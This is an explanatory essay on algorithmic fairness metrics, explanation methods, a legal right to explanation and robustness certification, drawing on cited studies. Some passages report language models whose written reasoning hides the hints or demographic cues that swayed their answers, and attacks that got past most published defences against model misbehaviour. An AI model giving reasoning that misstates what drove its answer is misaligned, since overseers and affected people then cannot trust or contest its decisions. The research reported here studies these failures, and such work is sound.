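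| | Cases flagged in group A | Cases flagged in group B | Gap | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 85 | 25 | 145 |
| Lower cut-off for group A | 70 | 85 | 15 | 155 |
| Higher cut-off for group B as well | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |

The first change helps group A but leads to more unnecessary scans. If the hospital will not accept any more of those, it can still close the gap by raising the cut-off for group B, but this misses 15 more cancers in group B and helps nobody in group A. The last row has perfect parity but finds the fewest cancers.

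Fairness software tends towards this result because it usually searches for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality condition. Changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain some. The software therefore raises a few uncertain cases in the worse-off group and lowers a few in the better-off one. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group would mean overriding more confident predictions.

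Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the better-off group's rate fell as the other group's rose. This alone doesn't prove that the loss was needless, since one group gained. Their further test on a standard income dataset is more convincing, because they gave women the same increase in positive predictions as the usual method without reducing men's.

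One proposal is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. With a floor of 70% in the cancer example, the options in the last two rows both pass, and the hospital has no reason to choose the one that finds fewer cancers. A floor usually lowers accuracy more than an equality rule does for the same reduction in the gap, and someone has to decide how high to set it.

Levelling down is sometimes defensible. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them. Both governments made access equal, so a measure of the gap would give the same result for Benton County's solidarity and Jackson's contempt.

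If the hospital has a fixed number of scans, a higher cut-off for group B frees some of them for group A, so group B's loss may benefit group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that models seldom contain information about such limits. They still consider gap measures a helpful warning that a system may be harming groups differently, but they object to using those measures to decide which model to deploy.

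### Gaps where groups overlap

Parity between men and women, and between Black and white applicants, does not guarantee parity for Black women. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

A model can satisfy a fairness metric for race and for sex separately but still violate it for a group defined by both, such as Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

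In real systems, error rates can differ widely between groups defined by two attributes at once, such as gender and skin color. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. IBM's misclassified 20.3% of women and 22.4% of people with darker skin, but 34.7% of women with darker skin and 0.3% of men with lighter skin.

The obvious remedy, checking every combination, soon produces very small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status produce 80 combinations. A bank with 2,000 applicants would have an average of 25 in each, and an approval rate of 50% among 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The bank could easily miss a real gap of 15 points or mistake a chance difference for a real one.

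### Fairness theatre

The seller of a model may not let the buyer inspect or retrain it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what such a buyer can achieve by adjusting the model's outputs. They examined early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students will not complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact them.

The researchers obtained 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario from 2008 to 2023. They could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained a similar model and treated it as a black box. They applied six published fairness methods to its predictions, separately for age, gender and residency, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

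One method, Modification with Bias Scores, tried to equalise the share of successful students whom the model correctly expected to succeed.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students predicted to succeed | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Unsuccessful students predicted to succeed | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The method shrank the gap between women and men on the chosen metric from 3.5 points to 0.3 by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, most of the students who went on to fail or leave would never have appeared on an adviser's list. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measured gap narrows while the errors that affect students persist or get worse.

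Two other methods widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. The researchers' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, and when the groups were defined by residency, that was international students. But the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and only 75.6% of domestic ones. One of the two methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 95.6%. The share of unsuccessful international students whom the model wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

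A fourth method made predicted success rates nearly equal across groups, at 44% to 50%. It would have flagged at least half the students, while advisers could handle perhaps 8% to 25%. The researchers count this as a failure. That seems a little harsh, because the method overlooked only 16.4% of unsuccessful domestic students, down from 43.8%, and a college with many more advisers might well want it. The last two methods changed few predictions or almost none.

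Small groups fared badly here too. The college's "unknown" gender category combined non-binary students with people whose data were missing, and the test data included only 42 of them. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded. Three methods raised the share of those 18 that the model correctly predicted would succeed from 66.7% to 72.2%, which is one more student.

The study covered one college and used a stand-in model, and the researchers themselves chose the rule that equated small groups with disadvantaged ones. It therefore cannot show how often colleges make that mistake, but it is a clear example of the portability trap. Many fairness methods assume that a favourable prediction benefits the person who receives it, as when a bank approves a loan, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed is not offered help.

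### Models without a single decision

A loan model makes one kind of decision about one population, but people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rank CVs, draft emails and answer medical questions. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no such model can satisfy the standard definitions of fairness across all its uses.

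Group metrics need a defined population and usually a known right answer, but a general-purpose model has no single population or set of right answers. Developers can't simply remove sensitive information from the training text, because language is full of it, and models can guess an author's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Information that is improper in one use may be essential in another. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. Even if two models are each fair, a system that feeds the output of one into the other might not be.

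Anthis and colleagues make a stronger claim of "impossibility" than the theorems about conflicting metrics do, though they say that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that partial fairness remains an open question. Their argument against certifying a language model as fair in general is convincing, but an employer can still measure a model's errors in ranking CVs for a particular job. They recommend tests of that sort, and they want developers to share data on how people use their models.

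Equal treatment is sometimes the wrong goal, as when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis in February 2024. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. It added 16,000 new questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director is allowed to restrict its search to Reform Jews, although most employers are not allowed to consider religion.

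Difference awareness is the share of questions on which a model picks the right group when the question calls for a distinction between groups. A second measure, contextual awareness, falls when the model also distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. In late 2024, two models that scored at least 0.95 on established fairness benchmarks seldom exceeded 0.75 on either measure. Prompting models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer that they were not.

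Newer models can do better with a different prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspected that models often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether a situation justified different treatment before answering. This prompt produced higher difference awareness than all four alternatives in 28 of 40 model-dataset combinations. However, a model can also raise that score by drawing distinctions too freely, and giving it the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer.

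Four of the eight question sets that Wang and colleagues built depend on contestable values. In one set, the answer scored as correct is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, which many people would dispute. The researchers accept this and advise users to pick the sets that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight. Benchmarks that reward identical treatment also depend on values, though their users may not notice.

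### What fairness metrics have achieved

The *Gender Shades* audit led to improvements. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested software from the three companies it had publicly named. The error rate for women with darker skin had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Overall errors also fell at all three original companies, so the gaps narrowed mainly because the software improved.

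That is good evidence that measurement can help when a company can fix the problem and has a reputation to protect. But it only concerns accuracy. Someone who objects to police scanning faces at a protest has no reason to be reassured that the scanner now recognises everyone equally well.

Defenders also point out that the alternative to an algorithm is often a person with biases of their own. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects a candidate can nearly always give a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send out nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to test for discrimination in hiring. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more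 callbacks, but this did not establish which managers were responsible. An investigator studying an algorithm can examine its training data and the goal its designers chose, then change an applicant's details and run the algorithm again.

This argument is correct but limited, and critics of a model should compare it with the people it would replace. But Kleinberg and his three co-authors make their argument conditional on rules that require organisations to keep records and let investigators see them. A college whose model was closed to inspection could not carry out such an inquiry. Where a person makes the final decision, as judges do with risk scores, that decision also remains as hard to examine as before.

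In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) make a more modest case for formal work. They suggest that it can diagnose a problem, as the face audits did, draw fresh attention to an old injustice, or show that a promised technology won't work. In 2017, for instance, 54 experts told the American government that no method could reliably predict which visa applicants would contribute to society or commit crimes, and the immigration agency later dropped its plan to automate those judgements.

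Abebe and colleagues add that formal work can force decision-makers to state what they want. Most of the criticisms above don't apply to this defence, because it doesn't rely on a good score being proof of fairness. A college that had to write down which mistake it most wanted to avoid might have realised, before adjusting any predictions, that it needed to find the students its model wrongly expected to succeed.

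## Does a technical explanation give people what they are owed?

Technical explanations give people only part of what they are owed. They describe, sometimes wrongly, how a model's inputs relate to its output, but the person receiving them may want something else.

An applicant refused by the bank may want to know the cause of the decision, meaning the facts about her that lowered her score. She may want a justification, meaning a good reason for a lender to count those facts against anyone. She may also want to know what to change before she applies again or, if she suspects a mistake, enough information to contest the decision. If the model marked her down for her address, the bank can easily name that as the cause. This doesn't justify the decision, and she may not be able to move house, but it may give her grounds for a complaint if addresses in her city closely track race.

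### Kinds of explanation

Computer scientists call a model interpretable if people can read it directly. Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models. She gave the example of a short list of rules for predicting rearrest in Broward County, where ProPublica got its COMPAS data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that it would flag a 19-year-old man with no record because of his age and sex, and that these are poor reasons to jail him. Amsterdam also chose an interpretable model for its welfare applications.

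Other models are too complicated to read, so developers add a post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution, of which Shapley values are one form, gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "with £5,000 more income, you would have been approved". To find one, software searches for the smallest sufficient change:

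minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ approval threshold

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model's score and d measures the distance between x and x′. Someone has to choose d, which means deciding how much extra income is as big a change as an extra year in the same job.

A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be bad advice. For example, the bank might add an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to five points for each year in their current job, and require a score of 60. Someone who earns £35,000 and has been in the job for four years would score 55, so £5,000 more would be enough. But if she moved to a new job that paid £42,000, her years in the job would fall to zero and her score would fall to 42. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan described this kind of problem in 2020.

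Language models can also explain an answer by writing out their reasoning in ordinary sentences. This kind of explanation is the easiest to understand, but the text may not match the process that produced the answer.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among a model's inputs much as a team might divide its winnings among its members. The share of input i is:

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

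The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins S. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum equals the average change from i when the inputs are added one at a time in every possible order.

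Take a model with two inputs, income and address:

| Inputs taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Income only | 50 |
| Address only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 40. Address adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. The shares sum to 70, the difference between 20 and 90. On their own, the two inputs would add 30 and 20 points, or 50 in total, and the method splits the other 20 equally between them.

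The result depends on which comparison applicant the bank uses as the baseline. The one who scores 20 has a lower income and a less favourable address. Suppose the bank instead chose someone with the same lower income who lived at the applicant's address and scored 40. Address would then receive no points, because the two people share it, and income would receive all 50 points of the difference. If the comparison applicant instead had the applicant's income and the less favourable address, address would receive 40 points and income none.

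All three attributions are correct. Each explains why the score is 90 instead of a different comparison score (20, 40 or 50). In practice, software often averages over a sample of past applicants, so whoever picks the sample affects the attribution. A bank that was embarrassed about using addresses would have a reason to pick a sample that makes them seem less important.

### Do explanations match the model?

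An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. Well before 2025, researchers had serious doubts about the faithfulness of popular explanation methods.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input raised or lowered the score. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work and had no principled way to resolve them. Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may measure different things, as the three baselines did. But an applicant who receives one explanation can't tell whether another method would have produced a different one.

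In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture led an image classifier to its answer. They replaced what the classifier had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, which should drastically change a faithful map. Some methods passed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which simple edge-detection software can do without any classifier.

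Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover methods that, like Shapley values, have two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, and the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. When models can be moderately complex, someone who uses such a method to infer how a model would respond to a small change in an input may do no better than random guessing.

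In the bank's model, an attribution of 40 points to income compares the applicant with a baseline that may be tens of thousands of pounds away. The score could rise and fall several times between that baseline and her income. It might even dip just above her present income, so that a small pay rise would lower her score. The theorems describe what can happen, but a simple model whose score always rises with income has no such dip. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that testing the model directly often works better. If the applicant wants to know what £2,000 more would do, the bank can add it to her income and run the model again.

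### What language models leave out

Researchers test a language model's stated reasoning by adding something to the prompt that sways its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". This made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 more likely to answer "A" on new questions. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

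Later models trained to reason at length before answering did better but still left out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so it wasn't omitting the hint for brevity.

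In 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested language models on a task closer to the decisions that worry applicants, screening CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, generally in favour of Black and female candidates. A rejected candidate who read the models' written reasoning would have found no sign of this, only ordinary remarks about skills and experience.

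The results depend heavily on the test. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions without planting hints, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Sometimes a model said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, in 0.04%. This is encouraging, but self-contradiction is only one way an explanation can be unfaithful. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. An employer can test its own system by changing the name on a CV and running it again, and should trust that result over the model's written reasons.

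### Do explanations help people decide?

Many organisations show explanations to the employee who makes the final decision, hoping that the employee will notice when the model is wrong. The evidence on whether explanations help with this is mostly discouraging.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then supplied AI models, some of them deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

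| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. This should have warned the clinicians, but they mostly missed it. Explaining the biased models produced a gain of about two points, which could easily be due to chance.

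Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve the human-AI team's accuracy any more than a simple confidence score did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem with interpretable models. In their experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 participants, seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its output but made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

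Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had an AI suggest the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route quick to verify, people followed fewer wrong suggestions. But checking a highlighted route through a maze is much easier than judging whether an address should be worth 30 points.

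People also have to want the explanation. In Chan's (2025) *Preference for Explanations*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions. They sometimes avoided explanations that might have exposed discrimination, and how often they did so depended on their financial incentives. A Harvard summary reports that the effect of incentives almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so participants were apparently avoiding an uncomfortable fact about their own profitable decisions. In a second experiment without the fairness problem, participants still undervalued explanations because they didn't foresee how useful these would be alongside what they already knew. For example, a loan officer who learns that the AI objected to an employment gap can discount the warning if she knows the gap had a harmless reason.

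### The moral case for a right to explanation

None of this settles whether people are owed an explanation. Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* gives the best-known argument that they are, starting from what an explanation would let someone do.

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers dismissed partly because of it could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh argues that they lost the means of "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. People need this ability most when dealing with institutions that have power over them and that they can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and most lenders.

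For Vredenburgh, an interest supports a right if it is weighty, widely shared and under threat, and if the proposed protection is necessary and its burden tolerable. A critic might first object that an explanation is not necessary, since people could perhaps manage with evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm, for example, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have seen its significance without knowing why the employer thought the test relevant to the job.

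The right therefore includes a justification, meaning the relevant rules and the main reasons for them. It also includes causal information, but of a different kind from Shapley values or counterfactuals. Vredenburgh wants applicants to know what generally helps people repay loans, given the bank's rules, and not just which inputs change the score. An applicant who learns that lower debt helps people repay can improve her finances. If she learns only that the model gives higher scores to people with older accounts, she may just keep an unused account open.

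To keep costs tolerable, Vredenburgh would let institutions describe their rules at a high level and provide experts, free of charge, to help people use the descriptions. A general description can be enough for people to correct mistakes. An Australian government system estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, which led it to send mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once the public knew the general method, people could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own case. Vredenburgh also cites an Indiana state senator's complaint about automated welfare decisions. People who received a notice for "failure to cooperate" used to be able to ring a caseworker, who could tell them which signature was missing.

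The weakest part of Vredenburgh's argument is the claim that software can explain complex models cheaply. The evidence on faithfulness gives reason to doubt it, and Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified account may create only an illusion of understanding. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque procedure altogether when it distributes serious harms or entitlements and people have no chance to understand how to comply with the rules. This is demanding, but it seems right for decisions about jail or welfare. A lender that cannot explain its model could also use a simpler one.

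### Objections to the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can supply the kind people want. People often need to know the reasons for a decision to judge whether it is fair or to plan around it. An opaque model may have no reasons to extract, only inputs that affected the decision. Taylor recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead, and cites New York City's audits of hiring software as a partial example.

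In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that the most popular versions of the right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure the goods that matter. They accept that some unjustified decisions can be detected only through an explanation, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to verify that they are rare, because mistakes that only an explanation would reveal stay hidden where nobody receives one.

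An audit of outcomes could reveal bias in a hiring model that gives plausible explanations. It is less useful to a person whose file contains someone else's debts, because her case barely affects the average. Audits and explanations catch different mistakes, and an institution with much power over people ought to provide both.

Cordasco and Véliz object in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that explanations can make decisions worse. To support self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable and open to independent checking. These demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. For instance, an editor may recognise an original novel without being able to prove its merits. If the editor could use only reasons that a rejected author could check, such as length or past sales, the publisher's list would probably become duller. Cordasco and Véliz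 conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may require detailed explanations in particular settings.

Their argument is weaker against the bank, which knows in advance what it wants to predict. It also leaves room for opaque software that supports human decisions. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues that people need to be able to explain the decision, not the model. Buijsman would avoid systems that largely replace human judgement and leave staff to check outputs. A bank could instead use a model to find missing documents and unusual entries, and have a loan officer decide for reasons she can state.

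### What European law requires

European law already gives people a right to an explanation so that they can contest decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

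The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The right's main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, so the company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied.

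An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, among other things. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the company must also explain why the actual assessment differed from what it had told CK, and a counterfactual would not do that. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

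The judgment doesn't require the company to show that its criteria are good. If Dun & Bradstreet had faithfully explained that CK's address lowered her score, she would have known what caused the decision and had something to dispute, but she would still have had no justification for it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person can ask whoever used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in employment, education and essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already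 provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

It is also unsettled whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify these systems as high-risk start to apply. On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the Act's timetable after the amendments of July 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions.

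Consumer groups want regulators to read Article 86 broadly. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for guidelines under which explanations would help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight, and file a complaint. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. These proposals follow the court's reasoning fairly closely, since a right to complain is of little use to someone who can't tell whether anything went wrong.

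### Human decisions are opaque too

Defenders of AI often reply that people can't explain their decisions very well either, and there is good evidence for this. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position when asked for their reasons. The language models that favoured option "A" did something very similar.

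This is a good argument against requiring software to reveal its inner workings perfectly when a loan officer need only say that the application "didn't feel right", but a weak one against a right to explanation. The right Vredenburgh defends covers opaque bureaucracies too, and Vredenburgh's first example is Kafka's *The Trial*. A justification also doesn't have to be an accurate account of what someone was thinking. An appeal court can examine whether a judge's written reasons support the verdict, even if something else influenced the judge. A bank can likewise state its rules and reasons and reverse any decision that they don't support.

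The comparison is not entirely in people's favour, since an algorithm is easier to test for discrimination. But an applicant can tell a loan officer about an illness that the form had no box for, and the officer can reconsider. (Being heard may also matter to her as a form of respect, even if the answer stays the same.)

A single model can also decide far more cases than any one officer, so a faulty rule in it applies to everyone the model assesses. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. An applicant can try another branch if one officer misjudges her, but she has nowhere else to go if every lender buys the same score. The company that produces the score therefore owes her a better explanation than the officer would.

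## What do robustness tests and data quality checks guarantee?

Robustness tests can guarantee that a model's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. Data quality checks can establish that the records behind the model are accurate and describe the right people. Applicants need both, because even a well-explained refusal is hard to accept if a £100 typing error would have changed it to an approval. But a model can still be consistently wrong, or rely on accurate records that measure the wrong thing.

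### Worst-case error

A tester who wants to measure robustness must first choose which changes to allow, for example any change of up to 2% in an applicant's recorded income. The worst-case error is the share of cases in which at least one allowed change makes the model wrong:

worst-case error = share of cases (x, y) where f(x + δ) ≠ y for some allowed δ

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, f is the model and δ is the change. The change may be zero, so mistakes on unchanged inputs count too.

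The worst-case error can be far higher than the average error. Suppose a tester tries 100 altered versions of every application, and the model gets 99 of each 100 right. The average error is 1%, but the worst-case error is 100%, because every application has one version that the model gets wrong. The average matters more for typing errors, which are more or less random, while the worst case matters more when someone is looking for a change that will get them the answer they want.

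Nobody can try every allowed change to find the worst case, and a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that stronger attacks had broken many image-classifier defences that had seemed to work. Defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences meant to stop people from making a language model misbehave. Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

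### A certified radius

Randomized smoothing replaces the search with a proof. It turns any image classifier into a "smoothed" one, which makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every photo that differs from the original by less than R:

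**R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]**

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and 10% "wolf", R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof uses the least stable classifier that fits these figures. If "dog" and "wolf" are the only possible answers, this classifier separates them by a straight boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the photo, so that 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "dog" side. Changing the photo can move all the copies towards the boundary. After a move of 0.32 (0.64 standard deviations), 74% of the copies are still on the "dog" side. After a move of 0.64 (1.28 standard deviations), the photo is on the boundary and the copies split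 evenly, so "dog" keeps its majority for any smaller change. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

The radius is a distance, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. Within 0.64, someone could change 100 pixel values by about 16 of the usual 255 brightness levels each, or 1,000 values by about 5. Brightening a whole colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels by a single level moves it about 1.5, which is outside the radius, although nobody would see the difference. The classifier would probably still answer "dog", but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

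Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photos on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Radius | Right on unaltered photos | Certifiably right throughout the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

These results are from 2019 and are a poor guide to what is possible now, but they illustrate a drawback of the method. Larger radii generally need more noise, which makes the photos harder to recognise.

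The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and to one photo at a time. The tester has to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester can choose. Within these limits, and unlike any ordinary test, it covers every possible change smaller than R, including ones no attacker has thought of yet.

A certified radius guarantees that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input, even if that answer is wrong. If the classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies of a dog photo "wolf", the radius is still 0.64 and the certified answer is "wolf". A classifier that calls every photo a wolf has an infinite radius, just as a bank that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust. Stability isn't always desirable. On a scanned prescription, a decimal point a few pixels wide separates 1.5 mg from 15 mg, and a model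 certified over a large enough radius would have to read both as the same dose.

### Inputs from somewhere else

A worst-case test starts from inputs like those the developers already have, so it may not cover distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it processes in use. If a bank that has lent only to salaried city workers begins lending to farmers, a farmer's application is not a slightly altered version of a city worker's, and a guarantee that holds within a radius of the old applications does not cover it. Amsterdam encountered this kind of shift when it piloted its welfare model.

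A test can differ from real use in subtle ways. In *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note that small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers, but exams written for people seldom repeat a question in different wordings. They also discuss benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with harder arithmetic.

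Image software may have trouble with faces from a new population. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) analysed 733,780 readings that commercial emotion software produced from the faces of staff at a Chinese technology organisation. The software gave "angry" an average probability of 19.4%, against about 5% on Western test sets. Sun interprets this as a bias against neutral Asian faces, but the comparison is loose. The average covers all the readings, not just those of neutral faces, nobody asked the employees how they felt, and people may scowl more at work than in test photos. Sun also describes the software as trained on Western data in one place and as fine-tuned on Asian faces in another, which makes the cause harder to identify.

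Testers can measure the drop in accuracy directly if they have data from the new setting. Otherwise, they have to guess what will change.

### Four checks on data

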